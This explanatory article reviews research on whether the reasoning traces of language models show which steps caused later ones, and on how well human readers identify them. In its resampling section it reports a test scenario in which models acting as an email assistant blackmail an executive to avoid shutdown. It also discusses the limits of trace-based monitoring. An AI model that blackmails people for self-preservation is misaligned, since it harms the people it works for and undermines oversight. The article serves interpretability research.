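# Why readers impose causal story structure on machine reasoning traces

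## Reasoning traces and three kinds of dependence between steps

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a large language model writes before it gives its final answer. Writing a trace helps models solve more problems in mathematics and logic, which is the main reason for the practice. Overseers, meaning people who judge how a model reached its answer or whether it behaved well, now also read the trace as evidence. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, notes that OpenAI credited this monitoring with helping it to catch misaligned behaviour in a model during training. Researchers in other fields rely on traces too. Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used traces also treated them as a way of interpreting the model.

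Readers tend to treat a trace as a story of how the model reached its answer, with each step causing the next. Experiments since 2025 cast doubt on this reading. People often misidentify the steps a model relied on, and they often agree with each other on the wrong ones. Long-standing psychological research on how readers find causes in stories may explain part of this error. To explain it, we first need to define what a trace is and what it means for one step to depend on another.

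### How a model writes a trace

A language model handles text in tokens, pieces about as long as a word, and produces them one at a time. It processes the user's question in a round of computation and outputs one token. The software adds that token to the end of the text, and the model processes the whole sequence again to produce the next one. For example, after "four trays of six eggs make", a model might add "24", then process the entire text, including the 24, to produce "eggs". The model produces the whole trace and the final answer this way.

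Each round allows only a limited number of consecutive operations. Most language models are transformers, networks that pass the text upwards through a stack of layers in every round. Results from the upper layers can return to the lower ones only if the model writes a token and reads it back in, as Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. A calculation that needs more consecutive operations than one round allows must therefore go through the trace. One round can still allow many operations, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the upper limit for the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models at 11,662 between one token and the next.

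Researchers divide a trace into steps to study it. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) counts every sentence as a step, whatever its function, so both a multiplication and "Okay, let's see" are steps.

### Narrated, logical and causal dependence

Take an invented question. A farmer fills four trays with six eggs each and then breaks three eggs; how many are left? Suppose that a model writes this trace:

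1. Four trays of six eggs make 24 eggs.
2. Okay, let me take this slowly.
3. Broken eggs cannot be sold.
4. So 21 eggs are left.

Step 4 depends on an earlier step in three different senses, and in each sense the earlier step is a different one.

Narrated dependence is a link between steps that the wording presents or a reader perceives. "So" is a connective, a word that signals how two pieces of text are related, and here it signals a result. Since "so" comes right after step 3, the ordinary reading is that 21 eggs remain because broken eggs cannot be sold.

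Logical dependence is a link in which one step is a premise needed to derive another. Step 4 gets 21 by subtracting 3 from 24. The 3 is in the question and the 24 comes from step 1, so step 4 depends logically on step 1. Whether broken eggs can be sold doesn't affect the subtraction. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) uses a working definition in which an earlier step is a premise if the next step directly relies on information from it. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) define premises more strictly in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, as a minimal set of earlier steps that, together with the question, is enough to derive the new step. Neither definition refers to what the model does, so a reader could mark all the logical links in a trace without knowing that a machine had written it.

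A later step causally depends on an earlier one if changing or removing the earlier step changes what the model writes later, and testing this requires running the model again. Suppose a researcher deletes step 1, keeps the rest, and the model still writes that 21 eggs are left. This would be unsurprising, because the question still contains the four trays and the six eggs, and the model can redo the multiplication within a single round. The researcher then restores step 1 and deletes step 2, "Okay, let me take this slowly", and the model writes "Wait, how many trays were there?" in place of step 4. By this removal test, one of several measures of causal dependence, step 4 depends on step 2, even though step 2 contains no information about eggs.

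The outcome is contrived, but Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg found a similar one in a real trace. The question was how many metres James runs in a week if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The model's second sentence restated all these numbers, and its seventh was "Each sprint is 60 meters." Deleting the second sentence left the seventh unchanged, even though the second contained the premise that the seventh repeats. When the fourth sentence, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", was deleted instead, the model replaced the seventh with one beginning "So first, maybe I should find", although the fourth didn't contain that premise.

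Logical and causal links still overlap a good deal. Liu and colleagues compare a model's predictions for each step when it has the whole earlier trace, only the question and the logical premises, or the question alone. By that measure, between 18 and 26 per cent of one model's dependence on earlier steps lies outside the logical premises, depending on the task, and the rest lies within them.

### Tokens as state

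An empty remark that matters more than a premise looks odd if the trace is an explanation. It looks less odd on the account that Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) give in *State over Tokens*. They propose that the tokens of a trace serve as state, the term in computing for the information that fixes where a process stands and what it can do next. On this view the tokens carry a computation from one round to the next and do not report it. The account starts from the writing cycle, put as a rule:

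S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k))

S(0) is the user's input and S(k) is the sequence after k rounds. M is the model, M(S(k)) is the one token it computes from that sequence, and ⊕ means "followed by". M stays the same in every round, and only the sequence grows. In practice the software stores some internal results to save time, but the model could recompute all of them from the tokens. The sequence therefore needs to contain whatever the next round uses, but nothing else. A log of past work would have to show which computations took place, but the sequence cannot show this because many different computations can produce the same sequence.

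Levy and colleagues illustrate the point with a person in a room with a problem written on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to what it was when they entered. In each interval they can read the board, think, and add one word. They would write down the results they will need and leave out most of the thinking behind them. They might also use abbreviations or a private code, and an onlooker could easily misread the board.

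The picture exaggerates the forgetting, as Levy and colleagues acknowledge in a plain-language version of the paper. In a more accurate picture, the person would reread the board from the top in each interval and reconstruct the mental work that led to each word. A transformer in effect recovers its earlier internal results this way, so it can use more than the words themselves, but the words determine everything it recovers.

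Their other example is mathematical. The Catalan numbers, which turn up in counting problems, begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The first is C(0) = 1, and each later one comes from all those before it:

C(n) = C(0)·C(n−1) + C(1)·C(n−2) + … + C(n−1)·C(0)

Suppose a simple function replaces the language model. It uses a formula to compute the next number from the sequence so far. Given 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, it pairs the numbers from opposite ends and computes 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42. The function needs all five numbers to compute 42, but few people would call "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" an explanation of 42, because the sequence doesn't show the products, the addition or the rule for combining the numbers.

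Levy and colleagues use this example to separate two mistakes that readers of traces make. One is to take the text as complete. A function could compute two Catalan numbers in each round and write down only the second; it would reach 42 in three rounds, and half the sequence would never appear. Language models also leave things out. Barez and colleagues describe a trace, from work by Arcuschin and colleagues, in which a model wrongly gave the longest side of a triangle as 16. It later added up the sides using the correct length, 13, without mentioning a correction. Some computation outside the text had replaced the number. The newest models can do a great deal of work without writing it down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, writing no trace, succeeds half the time on tasks of about 15 to 40 minutes. Such a model hardly needs a trace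 to count eggs, and if it writes one, it may have done the counting outside the text.

The other mistake is to assume that the model uses words in the same sense as the reader. Suppose that the Catalan function adds 10 to every number before writing it down and subtracts 10 when it reads the number back. The record is now 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, which looks like nonsense, but the function still returns 42. Levy and colleagues suggest that a phrase such as "I need to reconsider this approach" might similarly work inside a model as a marker for something unrelated to reconsidering.

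One of these two points has stronger support than the other. *State over Tokens* is a conceptual paper with no experiments. Its update rule describes how such models run, and the incompleteness of the text follows from that rule together with cases like the triangle. The rule also allows for a private code but does not imply one. Levy and colleagues acknowledge this when they ask whether training on human language might incline models to use words with their ordinary meanings. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think it does, because a model learns its language by predicting what people wrote, and human meanings help it do that. They add that this argument weakens as developers train models harder for success on difficult problems. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, build on the same argument and acknowledge that such training can make a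 trace illegible in practice.

The experiments so far mostly favour ordinary meaning. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) had small models move files whose locks opened and closed during the task. One model, Qwen3-8B, chose a locked file in 22.8 per cent of its attempts when it wrote no trace and in about 2 per cent when it wrote one. A row of dots as long as the trace did not bring the same benefit. When they replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from a history in which one lock differed, the model acted on the replacement even though it contradicted the model's own history. For that model, a statement that a file was unlocked had roughly the effect an English reader would expect.

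Other results fit the idea of state without requiring a code. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that replacing the intermediate values in a trace with random ones affected the final answer, while removing the tokens that held no results did not reduce performance. This is compatible with the sprint example, where a remark containing no result mattered, because the measurements differ. A remark can decide which sentence comes next without affecting the answer. In *Reasoning Primitives in Hybrid and Non-Hybrid LLMs*, Rawat, Flek and colleagues (2026) found that models trained to write traces were far better at tracking changing values. They call this consistent with the state account, which they say they tested only indirectly.

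### Faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers distinguish a trace's faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the computation that produced the answer, from its plausibility, or how convincing it is to a reader. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) takes its definition of faithfulness from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020). Barez and colleagues define faithfulness more strictly, requiring that the steps be sound, that the answer causally depend on them, and that they disclose everything relevant that shaped the answer. If a model makes a mistake in its reasoning and reports it exactly, the trace is faithful by the older definition but not by the stricter one, because the mistaken step is unsound.

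A trace can be highly plausible and still unfaithful. A valid proof shows one route from the question to the answer, but the model may have taken another. Nobody observes a model's decision process directly, so researchers can't compare the trace with it. They use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

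An overseer who has only the text can follow the wording and check the logic, and both kinds of link contribute to plausibility. Faithfulness depends on the causal links, which may not be visible in the text. In the sprint example, a reader looking for the premise would choose the sentence that restates the 60 metres, and a reader going by the flow of the text might choose one close to the target. Neither approach leads to the causal step, "let me break this down step by step". Across the whole test, participants found the causal step 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. This low score means that they seldom perceived causal dependence, but it does not show whether a reader's sense that one step led to another follows the logic of the argument or the way the text tells it.

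## How causal dependence between steps is measured, and how much of it the text shows

Researchers test for causal dependence by altering a trace in different ways and comparing different things afterwards, and their measures can give conflicting results for the same step.

### The removal test

The removal test that Levy and colleagues applied to the sprint trace has a short formal definition. Let q be the question and s(1), …, s(t−1) the steps before a target step s(t). M stands for the next step the model writes when it has the question and those earlier steps. The target depends on an earlier step s(c) if

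M(q, s(1), …, s(t−1)) ≉ M(q, s(1), …, s(t−1) without s(c))

where ≉ means "differs in meaning from". Levy and colleagues had the model choose its most probable token every time, so that only the deletion could change the result. A second language model then rated how similar the old and new versions of the target were, from 0 to 10. A rating of 2 or less counted as a change and 8 or more as no change, and they left out the cases in between. They checked 200 of the ratings by hand and found no errors.

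At least one step must separate the deleted step from the target. Otherwise, the model just writes the deleted step again.

A positive result means that a step affected the next sentence, but not necessarily the answer. In another of Levy and colleagues' traces, about the students in a dance class, the target was "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4." After they deleted "Let me calculate 25% of 16", the model began the sentence with "So, 25% of 16 is 0.25" instead. Both calculations give 4, so the deletion changed the method and probably nothing else.

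Always taking the most probable token can also distort the measured effect of a deletion. When two continuations are almost equally likely, a trivial deletion can change which one the model produces. But a deletion that makes the original sentence much less likely has no visible effect as long as that sentence remains the most likely.

### Overdetermination

Deleting a step may change nothing because the model can get the same information elsewhere. This is called overdetermination, meaning that several sources are each enough to produce the result. In the sprint trace, the seventh step states the 60 metres that both the question and the second step give.

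| Question gives the length | Second step gives the length | Can the model still write the seventh step? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | Only by guessing |

The second row is the deletion that Levy and colleagues carried out. The cases without the length in the question are hypothetical, but the outcome is easy to predict. A researcher who removed one source at a time would conclude that the seventh step depended on neither source, although the model must have got the 60 from somewhere. The dependence appears only when both are removed. The removal method can't test that case because q, the question, is on both sides of the formula, so the model always has it.

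A null result is therefore ambiguous, because the model may not have used the step or may have had a second source for the same information. Deleting steps in combination would resolve this, but 20 earlier steps allow more than a million combinations. The same ambiguity affects the human test built on this measure, where a participant who names a restatement as the source of a fact gets no credit.

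### Resampling

Instead of deleting a step, a researcher can let the model write the rest of the trace afresh. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, cut a trace just before a sentence S and had the model continue to a final answer 100 times. They then cut it just after S and did the same. The importance of S is the difference between the two sets of answers:

importance(S) = D_KL[p(answer without S) ‖ p(answer with S)]

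D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the sum, over all answers a, of P(a) × ln(P(a)/Q(a)), and it is zero when the distributions match. Suppose the model answers 19 half the time and 20 half the time when it continues from just before S. With S in place, it answers 19 in 90 per cent of cases and 20 in the other 10 per cent. The importance of S is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51.

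A model that continues from just before S often rephrases S, which shows little about what happens without S. Bogdan and colleagues therefore also computed a version called counterfactual importance, which uses only continuations whose first sentence differs in meaning from S.

They tested a 14-billion-parameter model on ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model began working towards an answer of 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. The model's chance of reaching the correct answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where it set out to convert the number to decimal first.

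Earlier researchers had often interrupted a trace and forced the model to answer. That method misses the effect of sentence 13, because the forced answer comes before the conversion that the sentence introduces. Across the 20 traces, forced answers made calculations look most important. Resampling gave more weight to sentences that set a plan or expressed doubt, because the calculations tended to follow once a plan was set.

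### Attention masking

Resampling measures the total effect of a sentence, including everything it leads the model to write later. To isolate direct links, Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence without changing the text of the trace, then measured how much the model's predictions for the words of each later sentence shifted. Attention is the mechanism through which a transformer uses earlier tokens to compute the next one. In the base-16 trace, one of the strongest links ran from the decision to recheck the 20 (sentence 12) to the observation that 20 and 19 conflicted (sentence 43).

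The masking scores agreed only loosely with the resampling scores. The average rank correlation was 0.20 (1 would mean identical rankings), rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this agreement substantial, given that the methods measure partly different effects and that resampling is noisy. Even so, a researcher would often pick out different links depending on the method used. Bogdan and colleagues also acknowledge that masking makes the model process information in a form that never occurs in normal use, and that none of their methods fully deals with overdetermination.

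### Why single edits mislead

Models often repair the damage that a researcher does to a trace. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, found that content removed at one point frequently came back a few sentences later. They resampled repeatedly until it stayed away, and called the number of attempts needed the sentence's resilience. They then computed importance from only those continuations in which nothing resembling the sentence appeared again:

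importance++(S) = D_KL[p(answer | nothing like S from that point on) ‖ p(answer with S)]

In Macar and colleagues' test scenario, a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail. By ordinary counterfactual importance, all types of sentence in these traces mattered about equally. By the corrected measure, sentences that formed a plan mattered more than the others. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which a reader would naturally take as the motive, had almost no effect on the decision and stopped reappearing after one to four attempts to remove them. The researchers describe this as a null finding about the sentences, which leaves open whether self-preservation plays some part in the computation behind them.

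They also compared ways of inserting a sentence that might discourage blackmail, such as an expression of doubt. Sentences they wrote, or took from another model or context, barely changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences resampled from the model itself at that point had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The immediate effects differed less. Handwritten sentences shifted the plan in the next few words in 64.7 per cent of the blackmail cases, compared with 67.4 per cent for resampled ones. Many of the foreign sentences apparently had an effect at first, but the model later returned to its earlier plan.

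In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) found that an edit can alter the mechanism it is meant to test. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B add pairs of three-digit numbers step by step. A typical trace contained "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 =", and they changed the second 511 to 611. If the model relies on the written number, it should continue with 641. Across five such points in the trace, the model followed the edited number 39.3 per cent of the time on average. Even when it only had to copy the finished sum, it wrote the original sum in about half the cases.

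One explanation is that the model never needed the written steps, since it could work out the sum from the question. Another is that it normally uses them but switches to a different source when a number looks wrong. To separate these explanations, Kang and colleagues recorded the model's attention patterns in unedited runs and imposed them on edited ones, so that it drew on the trace as it usually would. At the step they studied most closely, the model then followed the edited number 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 21.1 per cent when its attention could adjust. Imposing attention patterns from other edited runs gave 14.7 per cent, so fixing attention did not by itself cause the rise.

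So at that step, the simple edit made the trace look much less important than it is in an ordinary run. The effect was weaker at most other steps, and three-digit addition is easy enough for the model to do without a trace. But such switching is possible in any task where a model has a second route to the result.

Some influences are also spread across too many steps for any measure of single steps to capture. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a wrong answer, and selected traces that led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from each question and added longer and longer portions of the trace after it. The model chose the hinted answer more often as the portion grew, usually with no sudden jump at any sentence.

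### Advantage

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, borrow a measure from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. The advantage of a step is

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Here s is the question plus the steps so far, and a is the next step. V(s) is the probability that the model, continuing from s, reaches the same answer as the original trace. Q(s,a) is that probability after step a is added. Du and colleagues estimate both by having the model continue 50 times from each point. A positive advantage means the step made the trace's answer more likely, whether or not that answer was correct.

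Their leading example comes from a trace on a competition geometry problem. At step 220 the model wrote "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup", and said it would check again. At step 305 it wrote "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A". Step 220 left the probability of the final answer unchanged, so its advantage was zero. Step 305 led the model to find a sign error in the point's position and raised the probability from about 52 to about 94 per cent, an advantage of 0.42. Step 305 does name a particular point, but a model can do that and find nothing wrong, so a reader could hardly have predicted the size of the difference from the wording.

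Unlike the divergence used by Bogdan and colleagues, advantage shows whether a step moves the model toward its final answer or away from it. The divergence can be large when a step moves probability from one wrong answer to another, even though the step brings the model no closer to its final answer. Du and colleagues also point out that counterfactual importance becomes unreliable when a model is nearly certain what to write next, because few of the continuations then differ from the original sentence.

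A step can have zero advantage even when the logic requires it. Suppose the model always answers 21 in the farmer's eggs problem. V is 1 before it writes "Four trays of six eggs make 24 eggs", and Q is 1 afterwards, so the step has no advantage. The answer still depends on the multiplication, but the model was already certain to reach that answer. Du and colleagues consider this result correct because their measure concerns how much a step improves the model's chance of success. Zero advantage therefore cannot distinguish an empty remark from a necessary step that the model was bound to produce.

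They found a related pattern when the prompt itself settled the answer. A small model judged 100 anecdotes about people's behaviour, with and without a hint that an expert favoured a certain verdict. At least one step clearly changed the probability of the verdict in 58 per cent of the traces produced without the hint, but in only 15 per cent of those produced with it. Yet the traces that Macar and colleagues transplanted could shift a model towards a hinted answer without the hint. If the same holds here, the hint and the trace may each be enough to produce the hinted verdict, and the trace will appear to have no effect as long as the hint is present.

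With fifty continuations at each point, a comparison between neighbouring points reliably detects only differences of about 0.28 or more. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 392 continuations at each point. Du and colleagues therefore pool the estimates from neighbouring steps, assuming that the probability stays level between sudden jumps. They call a step consequential if it very probably shifts the level by more than 0.1 and the jump belongs to that step alone. The assumption can fail when the probability climbs gradually. In simulations where it rose evenly over five steps, the method attributed the climb to a single step 81 per cent of the time. They saw signs of gradual climbs in 4 to 13 per cent of real traces, depending on the model.

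### Reading importance from the text

Consequential steps were rare. In traces from Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that Du and colleagues ran without its extended reasoning mode, they made up 1.8 per cent of the steps in one set of test problems and 2.3 per cent in another. With extended reasoning, the share was even lower. The researchers then tested how well language models, acting as readers, could find these steps from the text alone. Four models of up to 32 billion parameters served as judges and rated the advantage of every step. The researchers also trained copies of the same models as critics, using measured values from other traces, before testing them.

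Du and colleagues scored each reader by its average precision. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are consequential, and they averaged it over every cut-off, from flagging only the few most suspicious steps to flagging enough to catch every consequential one. Random flagging scores about 0.02. Even a perfect reader would score less than 1, because the labels are estimates. To find a realistic maximum, or noise ceiling, they split the continuations in half and checked how well measurements from one half predicted labels from the other.

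The judges did poorly. Larger ones beat random flagging, but the best scored only a ninth of the ceiling on the first set of problems and a sixth on the second. Training helped a lot, mainly with traces that ended in a wrong answer. The ranges below cover the four critics and both sets of problems.

| Fine-tuned critics | Incorrect answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.18–0.32 | 0.065–0.10 |
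| Noise ceiling | about 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Precision among the top 0.5% of steps | 0.55–0.72 | 0.08–0.29 |
| Noise ceiling | 0.61–0.62 | 0.56–0.72 |

Du and colleagues suggest two reasons why critics do better on incorrect answers. First, when this small model goes wrong, the consequential step is often the one that states the answer, apparently because the model makes up an answer at the end instead of building towards it. A critic can find many such steps by flagging statements of the answer. Second, an obvious mistake may be easier to recognise than the step that put a solution on the right track. If flagging statements of the answer explains much of the critics' success with incorrect answers, that success is weak evidence that they understand the reasoning.

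The poor scores make sense because advantage depends on V(s), which is an average over all the ways the model might have continued, and a reader sees only one of them. To know that step 220 was idle, a reader would have to know how often the model would have found its sign error without that step. The same words could also have a different advantage in another model's trace. Even a reader who follows the argument perfectly can only guess at a step's advantage from experience with similar traces.

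It is uncertain how much better a text reader could become. The largest critic did no better than the smallest on the first set of problems, which suggests that the text contains little more information they could use. But the training traces covered at most 150 problems and came from one small model, so a wider range of examples might help. The model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text, may be a better source of information. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* (2026) reports that small classifiers trained on those activations can identify important sentences without the hundreds of continuations per question that resampling needs. Those classifiers predict importance as measured by resampling, so their success isn't directly comparable with the critics' scores.

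### Textual links and dependency graphs

Careful readers can agree closely on the links that a trace's wording presents. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) defined 14 types of link, such as a premise leading to a result, a plan leading to the step that carries it out, and a statement leading to a check of it. Four of them marked up 31 traces, with two working independently on each. Their agreement on links was 0.92 by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Values above 0.8 usually count as highly reliable. The annotators had designed the scheme and shared its guidelines, so untrained readers would probably agree less.

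That structure matched the masking scores poorly. Lee and colleagues computed the scores for traces by the model QwQ-32B on competition mathematics and used them to predict the textual links. The scores predicted the links better than chance, but no better than a rule that linked each step to the steps just before it. The scores and the textual links agreed mainly because both tend to connect nearby steps.

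Part of the mismatch may come from the measurements. Masking agrees only weakly with resampling, and Google's Gemini models, rather than people, marked most of the links in this comparison. Lee and colleagues used the models to annotate 1,260 traces beyond the hand-marked set. On the hand-marked set, the best model scored 0.646 for links, where 1 would be a perfect match. When they corrected 30 of the automatic annotations by hand, the score against the corrected version was 0.869. Better labels might somewhat improve the match with the masking scores, but even when readers largely agree on the links, those links may not be causal.

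In the same study, 79.6 per cent of the steps that contained errors had no chain of textual links to the final answer, and only 14.4 per cent had a chain that led to a wrong answer. An overseer who spots a mistake therefore shouldn't assume that it explains the outcome. Textual links can't establish whether the unlinked mistakes had a causal effect on the model's answer, and testing that would take resampling.

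Several tools from 2026 turn traces into "dependency" graphs without running such a test. In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) have Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read each pair of steps, choose a type of link and rate its strength from 0 to 10. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) prompt a model to draw the logical relations between steps, then weight each link by combining the model's stated confidence with the overlap in wording between the two steps.

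These graphs have other uses. Banfi and colleagues predict whether an answer is correct from the shape of the graph alone, with 65 to 70 per cent accuracy on graduate-level science questions. Ling and colleagues merge the graphs of several traces to write a better trace. But neither group deletes or resamples steps to establish the links. Each arrow records a second model's interpretation of the narrated or logical dependence between steps, so an overseer who treats the arrow as causal is relying on that interpretation.

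## How well people pick out the steps a model relied on

Levy and colleagues compared the links human readers draw between steps with the results of the removal test. In their AI narrative test, 80 university graduates read traces of school arithmetic and tried to name the earlier step whose deletion had changed a later one. This appears to be the only study that has scored people directly against measured causal dependence between steps, so the evidence on how well people do this depends heavily on its method.

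### The AI narrative test

The traces came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, two models that anyone can download. Both correctly solved the same 15 problems from GSM8K, a standard set of school math word problems. Levy and colleagues chose easy problems so that participants could focus on the links between steps instead of the math.

They applied the removal test to target steps among the first 20 in each trace. Each question listed one step whose deletion changed the target step and three randomly chosen steps whose deletion did not. A program then selected 50 questions so that the correct option appeared about equally often in each of the four positions and the two models and 15 problems were represented as evenly as possible.

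Participants saw the problem, the trace up to the target, and the four options marked within it. On-screen instructions said that exactly one option was crucial. As a hint, participants also saw the first words the model wrote in place of the target after the crucial step was removed. An overseer reading a trace in practice has neither the short list nor the hint. Levy and colleagues add that finding one dependency is easier than finding all of them, so they expect the test to understate the gap between readers and models.

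The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, an online service for paid research, and accepted only native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree. The task took about an hour and paid £11 an hour. The top half of participants earned a £2 bonus, and the top quarter earned another £3. Three extra questions checked attention, and 80 of the 84 participants passed. The researchers had registered their design and analysis plan in advance.

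### Scores and agreement

The average participant got 29.0 per cent of the questions right, or 14.5 out of 50, where guessing would have produced 12.5. Scores ranged from 12 to 48 per cent, with a standard deviation of 8.6 percentage points. If only luck had separated the participants, the standard deviation would have been about 6, so some people probably used better methods than others.

None of the participant characteristics that Levy and colleagues measured predicted higher scores. Participants with a background in science or mathematics averaged 28 per cent, and the others averaged 30. Those with bachelor's degrees averaged 28 per cent, and those with master's degrees averaged 29. Prior knowledge of reasoning traces, frequent use of AI and confidence in doing well didn't predict higher scores either. Every participant had a degree, so the study can't show whether education matters across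 a wider range of education levels.

Participants who took longer on a question were also no more likely to be right. The median time was 44 seconds. Over the session, participants sped up from about 81 seconds a question to about 43, with no reliable change in accuracy.

People's answers followed a pattern, even though their average score was close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of them chose the same option, which would almost never happen if they had picked at random. That option was correct on 10 of these 25 questions, or 40 per cent. The paper's abstract gives 42 per cent, which no whole number of questions out of 25 can produce. Over all 50 questions, the most popular option was also right 40 per cent of the time. It was therefore right more often than the average individual, but no more often when agreement was stronger. With only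 25 questions, the rate for similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 23 to 59 per cent.

Agreement by half the participants is also a modest standard. If half choose one option and the rest split evenly among the other three, two participants picked at random will agree a third of the time, compared with a quarter by chance. That gives a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.11, far below the 0.92 that trained annotators reached for textual links. Participants tended to favor the same answer on many questions, but they did not all choose it.

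The only clear difference was between the models. Participants scored 37.8 per cent on traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9 per cent on traces from Qwen3. The Qwen3 score is below chance, so something drew people away from the crucial step on those questions. The statistical analysis allowed for differences among participants but not among questions, and each model supplied only about 25 questions, so a few unusually misleading ones could account for much of the gap. The result is therefore weak evidence that DeepSeek-R1's traces are generally easier to follow.

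### What readers chose

The sprint question had four options: the sentence restating the numbers, the crucial "let me break this down step by step", the model's opening remark, and "First, let's understand the components here". The hint, "So first, maybe I should find", would follow just as naturally without the last option. Levy and colleagues do not report how participants voted on this question, but they do report the votes on eight others where at least half of participants agreed. The table shows four of these.

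| Problem | Target step | Most common choice | Step whose deletion changed the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | "Wait, is that right?" | The calculation of the discounted price | "Okay, let's see." |
| Download | A question about whether a restart loses all progress | The sentence reporting the restart | "First, let me break down the problem into parts." |
| Sheep | The start of a calculation, 4 multiplied by 20 | Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle | "Seattle has 20 sheep." |
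| Dance class | "Let me calculate 25% of 16." | The subtraction that leaves 16 students | The same step |

In the glasses problem, Kylar buys 16 glasses at 5 dollars each, with every second glass at 60 per cent of the price. DeepSeek-R1 calculated a total of 64 dollars and then wrote "Wait, is that right?" Most participants chose the step that calculates the reduced price of 3 dollars as the one the model relied on. The model still expressed the doubt when the researchers deleted that step, but when they deleted "Okay, let's see" from the very beginning, it went straight on to "Therefore, the total cost should be". The participants' choice was still sensible, because a doubt about the total ought to concern one of the calculations behind it.

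The content of "Okay, let's see" doesn't explain this. After reaching 64, a model can either state its conclusion or check it. If the two were almost equally likely, a small change anywhere in the text could have determined which one it did.

In the download problem, Carla is downloading a 200-gigabyte file when her computer restarts and she has to begin again. Qwen3 wrote a question about whether this meant losing all her progress. Most participants traced the question to the sentence in the trace that reports the restart, but the model didn't need that sentence because the problem contains the same information. The crucial step was the plan to break the problem into parts. Without it, the model wrote "Let me break it down step by step" instead of the question.

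The model had restated the deleted plan in other words, as it often did with deleted content in the experiments by Macar, Bogdan and colleagues. It might also have asked about the lost progress a few sentences later, but the removal test would count that delay as a change because it compares only the first new sentence with the target. The hint also closely resembled the correct option, and most participants still passed over it.

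In the sheep problem, Seattle has 20 sheep and Charleston has four times as many, so working out the target requires both facts. Most participants chose the first mention of Charleston having four times as many as the crucial step. The trace repeats this fact immediately before the target, so deleting the first mention removes no information. But Seattle's 20 sheep also appear twice, and deleting the second mention did change the target. Participants therefore couldn't have found the crucial step just by checking which facts were repeated.

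Readers did well on the dance-class question, where the step they would pick on logical grounds was also the one with the measured effect. In the question, 4 of 20 students take contemporary dance and a quarter of the rest take jazz. Most participants correctly chose the subtraction that leaves 16 as the source of "Let me calculate 25% of 16." The number 16 also appears in the sentence just before that one, but when the subtraction was removed, the model stopped to justify the number and wrote "Wait, remaining after contemporary?"

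Participants may have reached some other correct answers by matching words in the hint, without understanding the dependence between steps. In a problem about a saleswoman, the crucial step restated that she sold a third of her vacuum cleaners at the green house, and the hint contained almost the same words. In another problem, the crucial step and the hint both began with "for the jewelry". Even the small margin above chance may therefore overstate what participants learned from the traces themselves.

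### Problems with the answer key

Facts restated from the problem will tend to appear among the wrong options, because the model can also get them from the problem itself. A plan or a filler phrase has no copy there, so it may more often be the right option. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports the same kind of redundancy, finding that models recovered the correct answer from other steps after an important one was removed.

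In three of the nine published questions, including the sheep problem, the crucial step restates a fact from the problem, so the bias is only partial. These nine may not be typical. Levy and colleagues had a language model label every step as recall, plan or reasoning but did not use the labels in their analysis. Comparing scores across the three types would show how much of the poor performance comes from questions whose answer is a plan.

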